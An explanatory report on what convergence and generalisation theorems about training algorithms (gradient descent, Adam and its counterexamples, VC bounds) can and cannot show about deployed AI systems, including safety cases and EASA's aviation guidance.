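# Proofs about learning algorithms as evidence of how AI systems behave

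## What a proof about a training algorithm says

Machine-learning systems such as chatbots and image classifiers get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model does well on a collection of examples. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about these training algorithms. Some show that the adjustments converge. Others put an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, or on how much a single example can change the result. Most of this work is in optimisation theory and statistical learning theory.

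A developer who wants to release an AI system may offer one of these theorems as evidence to an assessor, who might work for a regulator, a customer or the developer itself. The theorem is about training, but the assessor has to judge the finished product, which people will use in ways nobody planned. The assessor therefore needs to know what the theorem implies about the product.

Such evidence fits naturally into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Six British industries already use this method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI. The developer states which system will run in which setting, names the outcomes that must not happen, and argues to a reviewer, claim by claim, that each outcome is unlikely enough. The paper's example threshold is a 0.1% chance of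 catastrophe over the deployment period. A theorem about training can support one or two of the claims in such an argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases for the company's own frontier training runs as an aspiration that the company is still building towards.

### The algorithm, the weights and the system

Training needs a loss function, which turns a prediction and the right answer into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) follows the standard setup, in which the expected risk is the average loss over the whole source of the data and the empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples. Nobody can compute the expected risk, because nobody has the whole source, so the algorithm works on the empirical risk instead. If the loss is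 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, a classifier's empirical risk is the share of training examples it gets wrong.

Gradient descent lowers the empirical risk in small steps. Write x for the full list of parameters and f(x) for the empirical risk at x. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization* (Bach, 2022) traces gradient descent to Cauchy in 1847 and its stochastic version to Robbins and Monro in 1951. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes far less computation. The optimiser Adam builds on stochastic gradient descent and also rescales the step for each parameter.

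The training algorithm is a rule, and the trained weights are the list of numbers it produced on one run with one dataset. The deployed system includes more than the weights. Clymer and colleagues call it a macrosystem, such as OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, describes sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring around the company's models. A developer can change these other parts without changing the weights, for example by adding a tool or switching off a monitor. So a theorem about the algorithm applies to the system only through the weights, and some of what makes the system safe or dangerous lies outside them.

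### What the theorems are about

Training produces a sequence of parameter lists x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, called the iterates. A convergence theorem shows that, after enough steps, the iterates come close to a stated target, such as a point of zero gradient. A generalisation theorem gives an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on the gap between training error and error on new data. Other theorems limit how much the algorithm's output can change when one training example is exchanged for another. Differential privacy is a well-known guarantee of this kind.

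A proof about one of these matters usually doesn't address the others. Weissmann lists generalisation as equally important to training but sets it aside, so those convergence results don't cover data outside the training set. But some proofs link them. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) start from the finding that the weights of deep networks often oscillate indefinitely. They prove that the stability of an algorithm's long-run behaviour is related to how well it generalises, even when the weights never settle.

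Generalisation theorems commonly assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed source, and that new data come from the same source. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) sets out these assumptions for the best-known framework, probably approximately correct learning. In this framework, an algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule whose error is at most ε. It must do so for every possible source of data, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Although the guarantee covers every source, it measures error on the same source that supplied the training data, so it assumes that inputs that were rare in training are also rare in use. If inputs occur with different frequencies in use than in training or testing, which is a form of distribution shift, the theorem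 no longer applies.

Bach calls the assumptions behind guarantees from training data strong and "often unverifiable". For large language models, the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) is false. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' web-scale training text as heterogeneous and not i.i.d., a mixture whose proportions developers choose.

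Theorems also differ in whether they are asymptotic, describing what happens as data, steps or compute grow without limit, or finite, giving a figure for the amount actually used. Weissmann proves an asymptotic result: if the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough and the loss is bounded below, the gradient of a smooth function tends to zero. The

 result doesn't specify how long this takes. Bach presents a "no free lunch" theorem that shows how slow convergence can be. For any learning algorithm and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a source of data on which the algorithm's average error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the matching term of the sequence, for every number of examples. An algorithm may therefore reach the best error in the limit on every source, yet still miss it by nearly 1/16 on some sources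 with any dataset that anyone will ever collect.

### Guarantees before training and after it

Bach also separates guarantees that hold in advance, for a training algorithm, from guarantees that someone computes afterwards, for one finished predictor.

A guarantee given in advance depends on facts about the world that the developer usually doesn't know. Suppose the true relation between inputs and outputs is continuous only in a mild sense, and the inputs have d dimensions. Then in the worst case the excess error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the error takes 64 times the data when d = 10, and about two quadrillion times the data when d = 100. Real problems are presumably easier, perhaps because the data occupy only a small part of the space or because the true relation is much smoother. According to Bach, it is fairly easy to check from data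 whether the first explanation holds, but not the second.

A guarantee after training can be much simpler. The developer fixes the predictor, gathers m fresh i.i.d. test examples, and counts the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, in the form Bach gives, the true error rate is then at most the measured rate plus √(log(1/δ)/m), with probability above 1 − δ. For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 1.7 percentage points, so a measured error of 2% supports a true error of at most about 3.7%. If the developer tests 100 candidate models on the same examples and reports the best, log(100/δ) replaces log(1/δ), and the margin grows to about 2.8 points.

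This calculation uses no theory of training, so it would also hold for a predictor written by hand. It requires that the test examples played no part in making the predictor and that they come from the same source as the inputs in use. A developer who wants a guarantee from the training data alone has to include an extra term to account for the size of the set of models the algorithm could have chosen, and for neural networks that set is enormous.

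### A worked example: gradient descent on a smooth function

The basic convergence theorem for gradient descent has a proof of a few lines. It assumes that f is L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes at a bounded rate:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

From this follows the descent lemma, which Weissmann derives and which limits how far f can rise above its straight-line approximation:

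f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Now let y be the point that gradient descent reaches from xₜ with step size 1/L. The middle term becomes −(1/L)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² and the last becomes +(1/2L)‖∇f(xₜ)‖², which leaves

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (1/2L)‖∇f(xₜ)‖²

So every step lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the gradient. Add up T of these inequalities, from t = 0 to T − 1. The intermediate losses cancel, and since f can never go below its lowest value f*,

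(1/2L) Σ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ f(x₀) − f(x_T) ≤ f(x₀) − f*

The smallest term in a sum is no larger than the average, so

min ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if the gradients stayed large, the loss would have to decrease without limit, which is impossible for a function that is bounded below. *Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* (2023) makes the same argument for other step sizes, with 2(f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) on the right-hand side.

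Suppose a language model picks the next token, or piece of text, from a list of 50,000. Before training, it gives every token about the same probability, so its loss is about the natural logarithm of 50,000, or 10.8. The loss can't go below zero, so f(x₀) − f* is at most about 10.8. L is harder to estimate. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, estimated smoothness along real training runs by comparing the gradients at successive iterates, and in many cases got values between a thousand and a million. With L = 1,000 and T = 100,000 steps, the bound on the squared gradient norm is 0.216, so at some step the gradient norm was at most about 0.46. With L = 1,000,000, the bound on the gradient norm rises to 14.7. To guarantee a gradient norm of 0.01, the theorem requires 216 million steps with the smaller L and 216 billion with the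 larger.

If the developer ran all those steps, the assessor would know that at some step the training loss was nearly flat around the current parameters. The theorem does not identify that step, and it need not be the last one, which normally produces the parameters the developer ships. The theorem also does not identify which stationary point (a point of zero gradient) the run approached, and a stationary point can be very bad. For example, if a two-layer network with tanh units and no bias terms starts with every weight at zero, every gradient is zero too. Gradient descent never changes the weights, so the theorem's conclusion holds exactly from the first step, but the network gives the same answer to every input.

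The proof also doesn't show how good the result is. *Convergence Analysis of a Momentum Algorithm with Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that for smooth functions in general, one cannot say anything about how fast the loss values or the parameters converge, only about the smallest gradient. The derivation involves only f, a single number averaged over the training set, and not the model's behaviour on any particular input. Two networks with the same f and zero gradient can therefore give opposite answers to a question that was not in the data.

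*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) shows that no algorithm, even a randomised one with access to higher derivatives, improves on gradient descent's rate over this whole class of functions by more than a constant factor, so a cleverer proof could not give a much faster rate. The paper also cites an older result that getting close to the global minimum of such functions takes, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A stronger conclusion therefore needs a stronger assumption. Weissmann proves that if f is convex, or bowl-shaped, the loss itself comes within c/k of its minimum after k steps, for some constant c. That result is far more useful, but neural networks do not have convex losses. Tran and colleagues tested whether the usual convex argument might still work for them, using a ratio that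 is at least 1 for convex functions. A weaker version of the argument still works while the ratio stays positive. The ratio stayed above 0.5 for a small image classifier and above 0.1 for the language model BERT, but it was negative for GPT-2.

### Five questions for any such theorem

The gaps in this example are not peculiar to gradient descent, and an assessor can look for them in any theorem about training with the same five questions:

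1. Is the algorithm in the proof the one that the developer ran?
2. Do the assumptions hold?
3. Are the constants small enough at the actual scale?
4. Is the quantity in the bound the behaviour that matters?
5. Do the conditions of use match those of the theorem?

The descent bound does not cover the algorithm used to train a modern language model, because the proof uses the exact gradient over all the data and real runs use noisy estimates from batches. In the standard stochastic version, which Tran and colleagues write out, each step still lowers the loss by about η times the squared gradient but may raise it by up to Lη²G²/2, where G² limits the average squared size of the noisy gradient. The bound on the squared gradient, averaged over T steps, becomes (f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) + LηG²/2. With η = 1/L, the second term is G²/2 however long the run lasts, which is half the limit the analysis assumed.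 A smaller η lowers the second term but raises the first, and with the best choice of η the bound shrinks like 1/√T, compared with 1/T for the exact gradient. Adam, whose step size changes during the run, needs a different proof.

The theorem's assumptions also often fail in practice. An L-smooth function has curvature of at most L in every direction, so with a step size η of 1/L, the curvature never exceeds 1/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, ran exact gradient descent on neural networks and found that the largest curvature typically hovered just above 2/η, the edge of stability. That is over twice what the theorem permits and slightly past the point where the descent lemma stops guaranteeing that the loss falls. The loss still fell over long periods, despite short-term fluctuations. Cai, Huang and colleagues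 (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, extended the idea to stochastic training with adaptive optimisers and found most checkpoints at this edge in language models of up to 787 million parameters. The effect disappeared when batches were small or when the step size became small enough, as it does late in many schedules, so the assumption may hold for part of a run.

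Tran and colleagues measured a quantity that nearly all smoothness-based proofs rely on, rather than smoothness itself. They checked whether the last step still points downhill according to the gradient at the new position. In almost every deep-learning experiment it pointed uphill on average, as if the optimiser were bouncing between the walls of a ravine. The exception was GPT-2 on one dataset, and even there the result changed when they shuffled the data or used a different dataset. This is stronger evidence than a large L, because it means that a milder assumption in place of smoothness would not make the usual argument work.

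All of these networks trained successfully, but the descent lemma does not explain why their loss fell. The loss curve is therefore better evidence than the theorem that training loss is low. Theorems are more useful for quantities that cannot be measured directly, such as error on data nobody has seen yet.

Generalisation bounds are often uninformative because of their constants. As Skalse points out, classical generalisation theorems do apply to neural networks, but they require far more data than suffices in practice, because they have to cover the worst function the network could represent. Learning theorists call a bound vacuous when random guessing would also satisfy it, and a bound can be vacuous even when the theorem is correct and all its assumptions hold.

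Even a tight bound may limit the wrong quantity, because most generalisation theorems bound an average, while safety tends to depend on rare events. A model that answers dangerously 3 times in 10,000 would still get through 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous answer about one time in twenty. At a million requests a day, it would give about 300 dangerous answers. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that are too rare to appear in evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. An average also counts a typing error and a recipe for poison equally unless the loss function weights them differently.

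Clymer and colleagues give an example of distribution shift that is a problem for any theorem that assumes i.i.d. data. Evaluators put some effort into finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, but the users of a popular system may together put in much more. These users choose prompts for their effect on this particular model and try again when one fails, so the prompts don't come from a fixed source. The descent bound is unaffected only because it doesn't involve inputs at all. A limit on how much any one training example affects the weights fares better, since it concerns only the training run and remains true whatever people type afterwards.

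## The Adam optimiser: a convergence proof that was wrong, then repaired

Adam is the default algorithm for training neural networks. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, and Meta and DeepSeek used a close variant, AdamW, for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper that introduced Adam included an incorrect convergence proof. Adam kept working despite the error, so it is a good first test of how much such a proof contributes to confidence in a trained model.

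### The update rule and the claim about regret

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out to give every parameter its own step size. At step t the algorithm computes the gradient gₜ on a batch of examples. Then, for each parameter separately, it does four things:

1. It updates a running average of the gradients: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
2. It updates a running average of their squares: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
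3. It corrects both averages for having started at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. It moves the parameter: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

The recommended settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The two β values set how far back the averages reach, which is roughly 10 steps for the gradients and 1,000 for their squares. The size of the gradient hardly affects the size of the step, because of the division in the last line. On the first step m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the parameter moves by almost exactly 0.001 whether its gradient is 5 or 0.005.

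The proof concerns online learning, in which the algorithm picks xₜ, then sees a loss function fₜ and pays fₜ(xₜ). The losses may change from step to step. Regret is the total that the algorithm paid minus what the best fixed choice would have paid:

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(x)

If R(T)/T tends to zero, the algorithm does as well on average as the best fixed choice. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T, so its average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. They assumed that every loss is convex, that the gradients and the distances between iterates stay below fixed limits, that η shrinks like 1/√t, and that β₁ decays towards zero. Even a correct proof would therefore not have covered neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Kingma and Ba acknowledged this and relied on experiments for non-convex losses.

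### The error and a counterexample

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, located the main error. Adam's effective learning rate for a parameter is ηₜ/√vₜ. A regret proof of this type arrives at a sum whose terms look like this, where x* is the best fixed choice:

(xₜ − x*)² × (√vₜ/ηₜ − √vₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₁)

The second factor is the change in the inverse of the learning rate. If it is never negative, replacing every squared distance with the largest possible one, D², gives an upper bound, and the sum simplifies to D²√v_T/η_T. Plain gradient descent with a shrinking step satisfies this condition because its learning rate never rises. Adam's learning rate can rise, because vₜ falls when a large gradient fades from the running average. The factor is then negative, and replacing the squared distance with D² makes the sum smaller, so the result is no longer an upper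 bound.

Reddi and colleagues showed that the convergence claim itself was false, so fixing the proof alone would not have been enough. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through 3x, −x and −x. The losses in a full cycle add up to x, so the best fixed choice is −1 and the worst is +1. Gradient descent with a small step size η moves x by −3η, +η and +η, a net change of −η per cycle, and reaches −1.

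Now run Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the value that the counterexample pairs with a slope of 3. Once the running average has settled into its cycle, v is 8.21 just after the large gradient, then 1.72, then 1.07. Away from the ends of the interval, the three moves are

−3η/√8.21 = −1.05η, then +η/√1.72 = +0.76η, then +η/√1.07 = +0.97η

which adds up to +0.68η. Adam drifts the wrong way, because the large gradient inflates v at the very step that uses it and so counts for about 1 instead of 3. A step size that shrinks like 1/√t doesn't help, since such steps still add up to any distance. Adam ends at +1, the worst point available. It pays 1 per cycle where the best choice pays −1, so its average regret settles at 2/3 per step.

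A β₂ of 0.1 is unrealistic, but the general theorem also covers values used in practice. For any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a similar sequence, with one large positive slope per cycle, on which Adam's average regret doesn't approach zero. Reddi and colleagues ran a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, in which the slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to +1. It did the same when the large slope occurred at random, with probability 0.01.

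*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v seen so far, so that the learning rate can never rise. In the simulation, AMSGrad went to −1, the correct value. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's convergence proof treated hyperparameters as equal when they were not, an error also present in the original Adam proof. They supplied a new proof. The paper that introduced AMSGrad had won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so neither peer review nor a prize is a good substitute for checking a proof's steps.

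### Why training runs were unaffected

GPT-3, the Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Because β₁ is below the square root of β₂ (about 0.975), these runs were all in the region where the counterexample applies, yet they trained well. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mismatch to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first, then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge, using a longer cycle for a larger β₂. A developer starts with the dataset and batch size, then tunes β₁ and β₂. The counterexample shows that no single setting is safe for every problem, but each problem may still have a safe setting of its own.

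Developers also watch the training loss, so they would notice if a run drifted to the worst point and would change the settings or stop. The false theorem did little damage because hardly anyone relied on it for something they could not see.

### Convergence when β₂ is large enough

Zhang and colleagues proved that a safe setting exists for a wide class of problems. Their theorem needs no convexity and no limit on the size of the gradients. Suppose the training data form n batches, with losses f₁ to fₙ whose average is f. The assumptions are:

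- Each batch loss is L-smooth, and f has a lower bound.
- The batch gradients are not too large compared with the full gradient: Σ‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ D₁‖∇f(x)‖² + D₀ for all x.
- The step size shrinks like 1/√k, where k counts steps or, with reshuffled batches, passes through the data.
- β₁ < √β₂, and β₂ exceeds a threshold that rises towards 1 as n grows.

If D₀ = 0, the smallest expected gradient norm so far tends to zero at the rate log T/√T. D₀ is zero only if every batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is, as can happen when a network is large enough to fit every example. If D₀ > 0, Adam only gets near the points of zero gradient, though the remaining error shrinks to zero as β₂ approaches 1.

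They also proved that a small β₂ can make Adam diverge. The simplest case has β₁ = β₂ = 0, where Adam moves every parameter by η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Take three batches with losses 3x²/2, −x²/2 and −x²/2. Their average is x²/6, which has its minimum at zero. If x is positive, the first batch lowers it by η and each of the others raises it by η, so x grows without bound over repeated passes through the data. A larger β₂ can avoid this because v changes more slowly, so Adam divides all three gradients by nearly the same number and preserves their proportions.

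The theorem is therefore a repair, but its threshold is far from the settings in use. For n randomly reshuffled batches, the usual practice, β₂ must be at least 1 − c(1 − β₁ⁿ)/n^5.5, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and only three batches, β₂ must be at least 0.99936, above the default of 0.999. With a thousand batches, β₂ would have to be within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, a difference that double-precision arithmetic rounds away. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the power of n is the best possible, and the true threshold may be much lower, but the theorem as it stands covers none of the language-model runs it was meant to explain.

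The qualitative claim that smaller batches need a larger β₂ has better support. Zhang and colleagues cite tests on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 or more. In their own sweep of 2,500 settings on two small image datasets, the error was low for almost any β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both were small. On these real datasets, settings in the bad region produced a somewhat worse model rather than the unlimited divergence of the constructed example.

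### Convergence to the wrong point

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, studied a simple problem. The data are independent draws of a random quantity X that takes one of two distinct values, and the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and X, so the best answer is the mean of X. The learning rate shrinks to zero, though not too quickly, and β₁² < β₂. Under these assumptions, Adam converges to the mean for every batch size if and only if the distribution of X is symmetric, which here means that each value has probability one half. Stochastic gradient descent converges to the mean whether or not the distribution is symmetric.

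Running Adam without its memory, a case the theorem excludes, shows where the bias comes from. Let X be 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, with one example per batch. Every step then has the same length whichever value is drawn, and on average nine steps go towards 0 for each step towards 1. The parameter therefore settles at 0, although the mean of X is 0.1. Longer memory and larger batches reduce this bias but don't remove it.

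A second theorem in the paper limits the damage. For strongly convex problems (those whose curvature never falls below some positive amount), and assuming that the data are bounded and that Adam's iterates stay bounded, the distance from the minimum is at most of the order of

(1 − β₂)/M + √η

where M is the batch size, once M is large enough. The first term is the permanent bias. With M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95 it is 1/640, and if the constants in front of the two terms are similar, it dominates only once the learning rate falls below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. GPT-3's learning rate ended at 6 × 10⁻⁶, and its batches were far larger than 32. The wrong limit is a fact about infinitely long runs, and in a real run the ordinary error from a finite learning rate would probably hide it.

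### A counterexample for every setting

The 2018 counterexample didn't apply when β₁ ≥ √β₂, and its large slope had to grow without limit as β₁ or β₂ approached 1, so Adam might still have worked when gradients were moderate. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removed both restrictions. For every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, it gives losses on the interval from −1 to 1 whose slopes never exceed 3 and on which Adam goes to the worst point, provided the step sizes shrink smoothly to zero while still adding up to infinity. The losses again repeat in threes, (2 + δ)x, −x, −x, where δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers use for language models, fail on the same construction, and Adam also fails on a version with randomly drawn losses.

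In this example, Adam can converge to the worst point with a loss too small for anyone to notice. A full cycle of losses adds up to δx, so when δ is tiny the worst point is barely worse than the best, and the average regret is only 2δ/3. According to the formulas in the proof, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.0027, which makes the average regret at most 0.0018. Raising β₂ to 0.999 lowers that maximum to about 0.000035.

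### Whether the theorems conflict

The two results don't contradict each other, as the last example shows. With δ = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam goes to the worst point, as Heilman and Mohanty proved. Raising β₂ to 0.999 on the same losses reverses the drift, so Adam goes to the best point. Any fixed setting fails for some δ, but once δ is fixed, some setting works. The formal theorems also bound different quantities. Heilman and Mohanty bound regret on an interval, with a projection step that keeps x inside it, while Zhang and colleagues bound gradients for parameters that can take any value.

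The symmetry theorem is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result. In the two-value problem, the batch gradients don't all vanish at the mean, so D₀ is positive, and Zhang and colleagues prove only that Adam gets close to the mean. Both groups find a leftover error that shrinks in proportion to 1 − β₂. Dereich and colleagues add that, for lopsided data, Adam actually has this error, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof.

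One dispute over details is still open. Heilman and Mohanty report gaps in the proof of a divergence example by Zhang and colleagues, including functions that are discontinuous for most values of a parameter. They think the gaps can be fixed, and the example is not the quadratic one above. But anyone who cites a theorem from this literature should say which version of the paper they mean.

### Smoothness and the edge of stability

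All the convergence results for neural-network losses need some form of smoothness, and the version in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is the classical one, with a single L. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective*, consider this inadequate for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They let the limit grow with the gradient:

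‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖^q) ‖y − x‖, with q between 0 and 1

Their best rate also requires, among other conditions, that the sizes of Adam's updates to different parameters are independent and follow the same distribution. To check this, they drew two random groups of 10,000 parameters from the same layer and tested whether the groups' updates had different distributions. The test found no difference, but it was very unlikely to find one, because two random samples from one pool will look alike whatever the pool contains. It also did not test independence. An assessor who reads in a paper that its theorem's assumptions have been validated should check how they were tested.

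The edge-of-stability experiments of Cohen and colleagues from 2021 raise a harder problem for the smoothness assumption. On a parabola with curvature a, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa at each step. With η = 0.1 and a = 19, that factor is −0.9, so the iterates alternate sides as they converge. With a = 21, it is −1.1, and they diverge. The threshold is a = 2/η. The classical proof treats L as a fixed property of the loss and requires η to be below 2/L. In the experiments, however, curvature rose to the threshold during training, so its final level depended on the step size. A developer who halves η to satisfy the theorem may find that the curvature climbs to the new threshold. The order of choice matters here, as it did for β₁ and β₂, because the theorem needs L to be fixed before η is chosen, while in training η is chosen first and influences the curvature.

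The same group extended the measurements to Adam in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). Adam divides each parameter's step by √v, so its stability depends on the curvature after this rescaling. With β₁ = 0.9, the stability limit is 38/η, or 38,000 at the default learning rate. In full-batch training, the rescaled curvature typically settled around this limit. The raw curvature could keep rising because v adjusted to compensate.

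*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), by Cohen, Damian and colleagues, offers an explanation of why the loss still falls at the edge of stability. When the iterates bounce across a ravine, the bouncing pushes them, on average, towards places where the curvature is lower. A central flow is a differential equation for the averaged path, with the bouncing smoothed out. The group derived such equations for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0, and found that they accurately predicted the paths of real networks over long stretches of full-batch training. The derivation is informal, so this is not a convergence theorem. It is still better supported than the theorems as an account of what optimisers do, because the group tested its predictions against real training runs.

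### What an assessor could take from a correct proof

Even a correct convergence proof for Adam, with every assumption verified for the training run, would show only that the gradient of the average training loss was small at some step, as the descent bound does for gradient descent. The proof doesn't depend on the content of the training text, so it would be the same whether that text taught the model to refuse dangerous requests or to fulfil them. An assessor therefore couldn't use it to learn how the model behaves.

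Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, notes that existing theory doesn't explain well why Adam does worse than gradient descent on simple random quadratic problems but consistently better than stochastic gradient descent on Transformers.

The failure examples may be more useful to an assessor than the convergence theorems. In the original counterexample and in the lopsided two-value problem, Adam gives too little weight to rare, large gradients. Safety training may produce such gradients, for instance from a few examples of a dangerous request that looks like an ordinary one. At practical settings the bias is probably small, and no experiment described here links it to unsafe behaviour. But the developer can easily check for it by reporting the loss on the rare examples separately, rather than only as part of the average.

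A safety claim can also be about convergence speed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied whether slowing further training could protect models whose weights anyone can download. They proved that a broad class of such methods has fundamental limits against a knowledgeable attacker.

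## Aviation regulation: a requirement for generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft and their equipment may fly in the EU. In March 2024 it published guidance saying that a company that puts machine learning into an aircraft should supply evidence from learning theory, in the form of a generalisation bound. In the same document, EASA conceded that the known bounds for neural networks are often too loose to use.

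### How EASA came to ask

Aviation engineers normally justify software by tracing its code back to written requirements. They can't do this for a neural network, because nobody wrote its weights. From July 2019 to March 2020, EASA worked on the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autopilots, using a network that guides landings from camera images. EASA called the resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a first major step towards "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training process as well as the code. The report extends the engineers' usual V-shaped plan, with requirements down one side and verification up the other, into a W by adding steps for preparing data, training the model and testing it.

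A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a neural network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains how a theoretical guarantee would enter the safety assessment. Engineers evaluate the trained model on test data, then give the performance guarantee and the known failure cases to the people who assess the whole aircraft system. For the guarantee to apply, the inputs in flight must come from the distribution that the developers identified beforehand, so the system needs a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee must also still hold when the network is moved from the development computers to the hardware on board.

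EASA turned this work into a concept paper, first issued in December 2021. Issue 02, of March 2024, covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2). It isn't law, but EASA may refer to it in certification projects. Three of its numbered objectives concern learning theory:

- LM-04: provide quantifiable generalisation bounds.
- LM-11: analyse the stability of the learning algorithm.
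- LM-14: verify the generalisation bounds using the test data.

Issue 02 also excludes systems that keep learning in service. This makes the mathematics easier, because a bound on one model's error no longer applies once its weights change.

### VC dimension and the bound under LM-04

EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The applicant should show that G is below some tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ. This probability is over the random draw of the training set, so δ bounds the chance that the developers happened to collect misleading data. It does not measure how often the system fails in flight.

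EASA gives the example of a bound that uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded this line of work in 1971. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling each point "yes" or "no", it contains a model that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

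Suppose each model in the family answers "yes" to every number above some threshold and "no" to the rest. A single number can get either answer, but no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. If each model answers "yes" only inside some interval, two numbers can get any combination of answers, but three can't get "yes, no, yes" in order, so the dimension is 2. Models that divide a plane with a straight line have dimension 3. For common neural networks, the dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

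Write d for the VC dimension and N for the number of training examples. The printed bound is

G < √((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ))/N)

The first term comes from counting the ways a family can label N points. There are 2^N possible labellings, but once N exceeds d, a family of dimension d can produce at most about (eN/d)^d of them. For any one labelling, the chance that its training error differs from its true error by more than ε shrinks exponentially as Nε² grows. Adding up these chances over all the labellings the family can produce and solving for ε gives a bound of this form. The 2N appears because the proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary set of the same size.

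For a network of VC dimension one million, which is small by current standards, with ten million training examples and δ of one in a million, the first term is 1,000,000 × log 20, or about 3 million, and the second is only 13.8. Dividing their sum by ten million and taking the square root gives a gap of about 0.55. A common textbook form adds 1 to the first logarithm, which raises the gap to 0.63. Both figures are vacuous for a yes-or-no task, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. To bring the printed bound down to 0.01, the developer would need about 1.2 × 10¹¹ examples.

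The bound's size comes almost entirely from the flexibility of the family. A much smaller δ would hardly change it, so a developer can advertise extreme confidence in a useless bound. EASA itself says that the values for large models are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It allows that sharper bounds may be found in future and mentions model compression as one way to get them.

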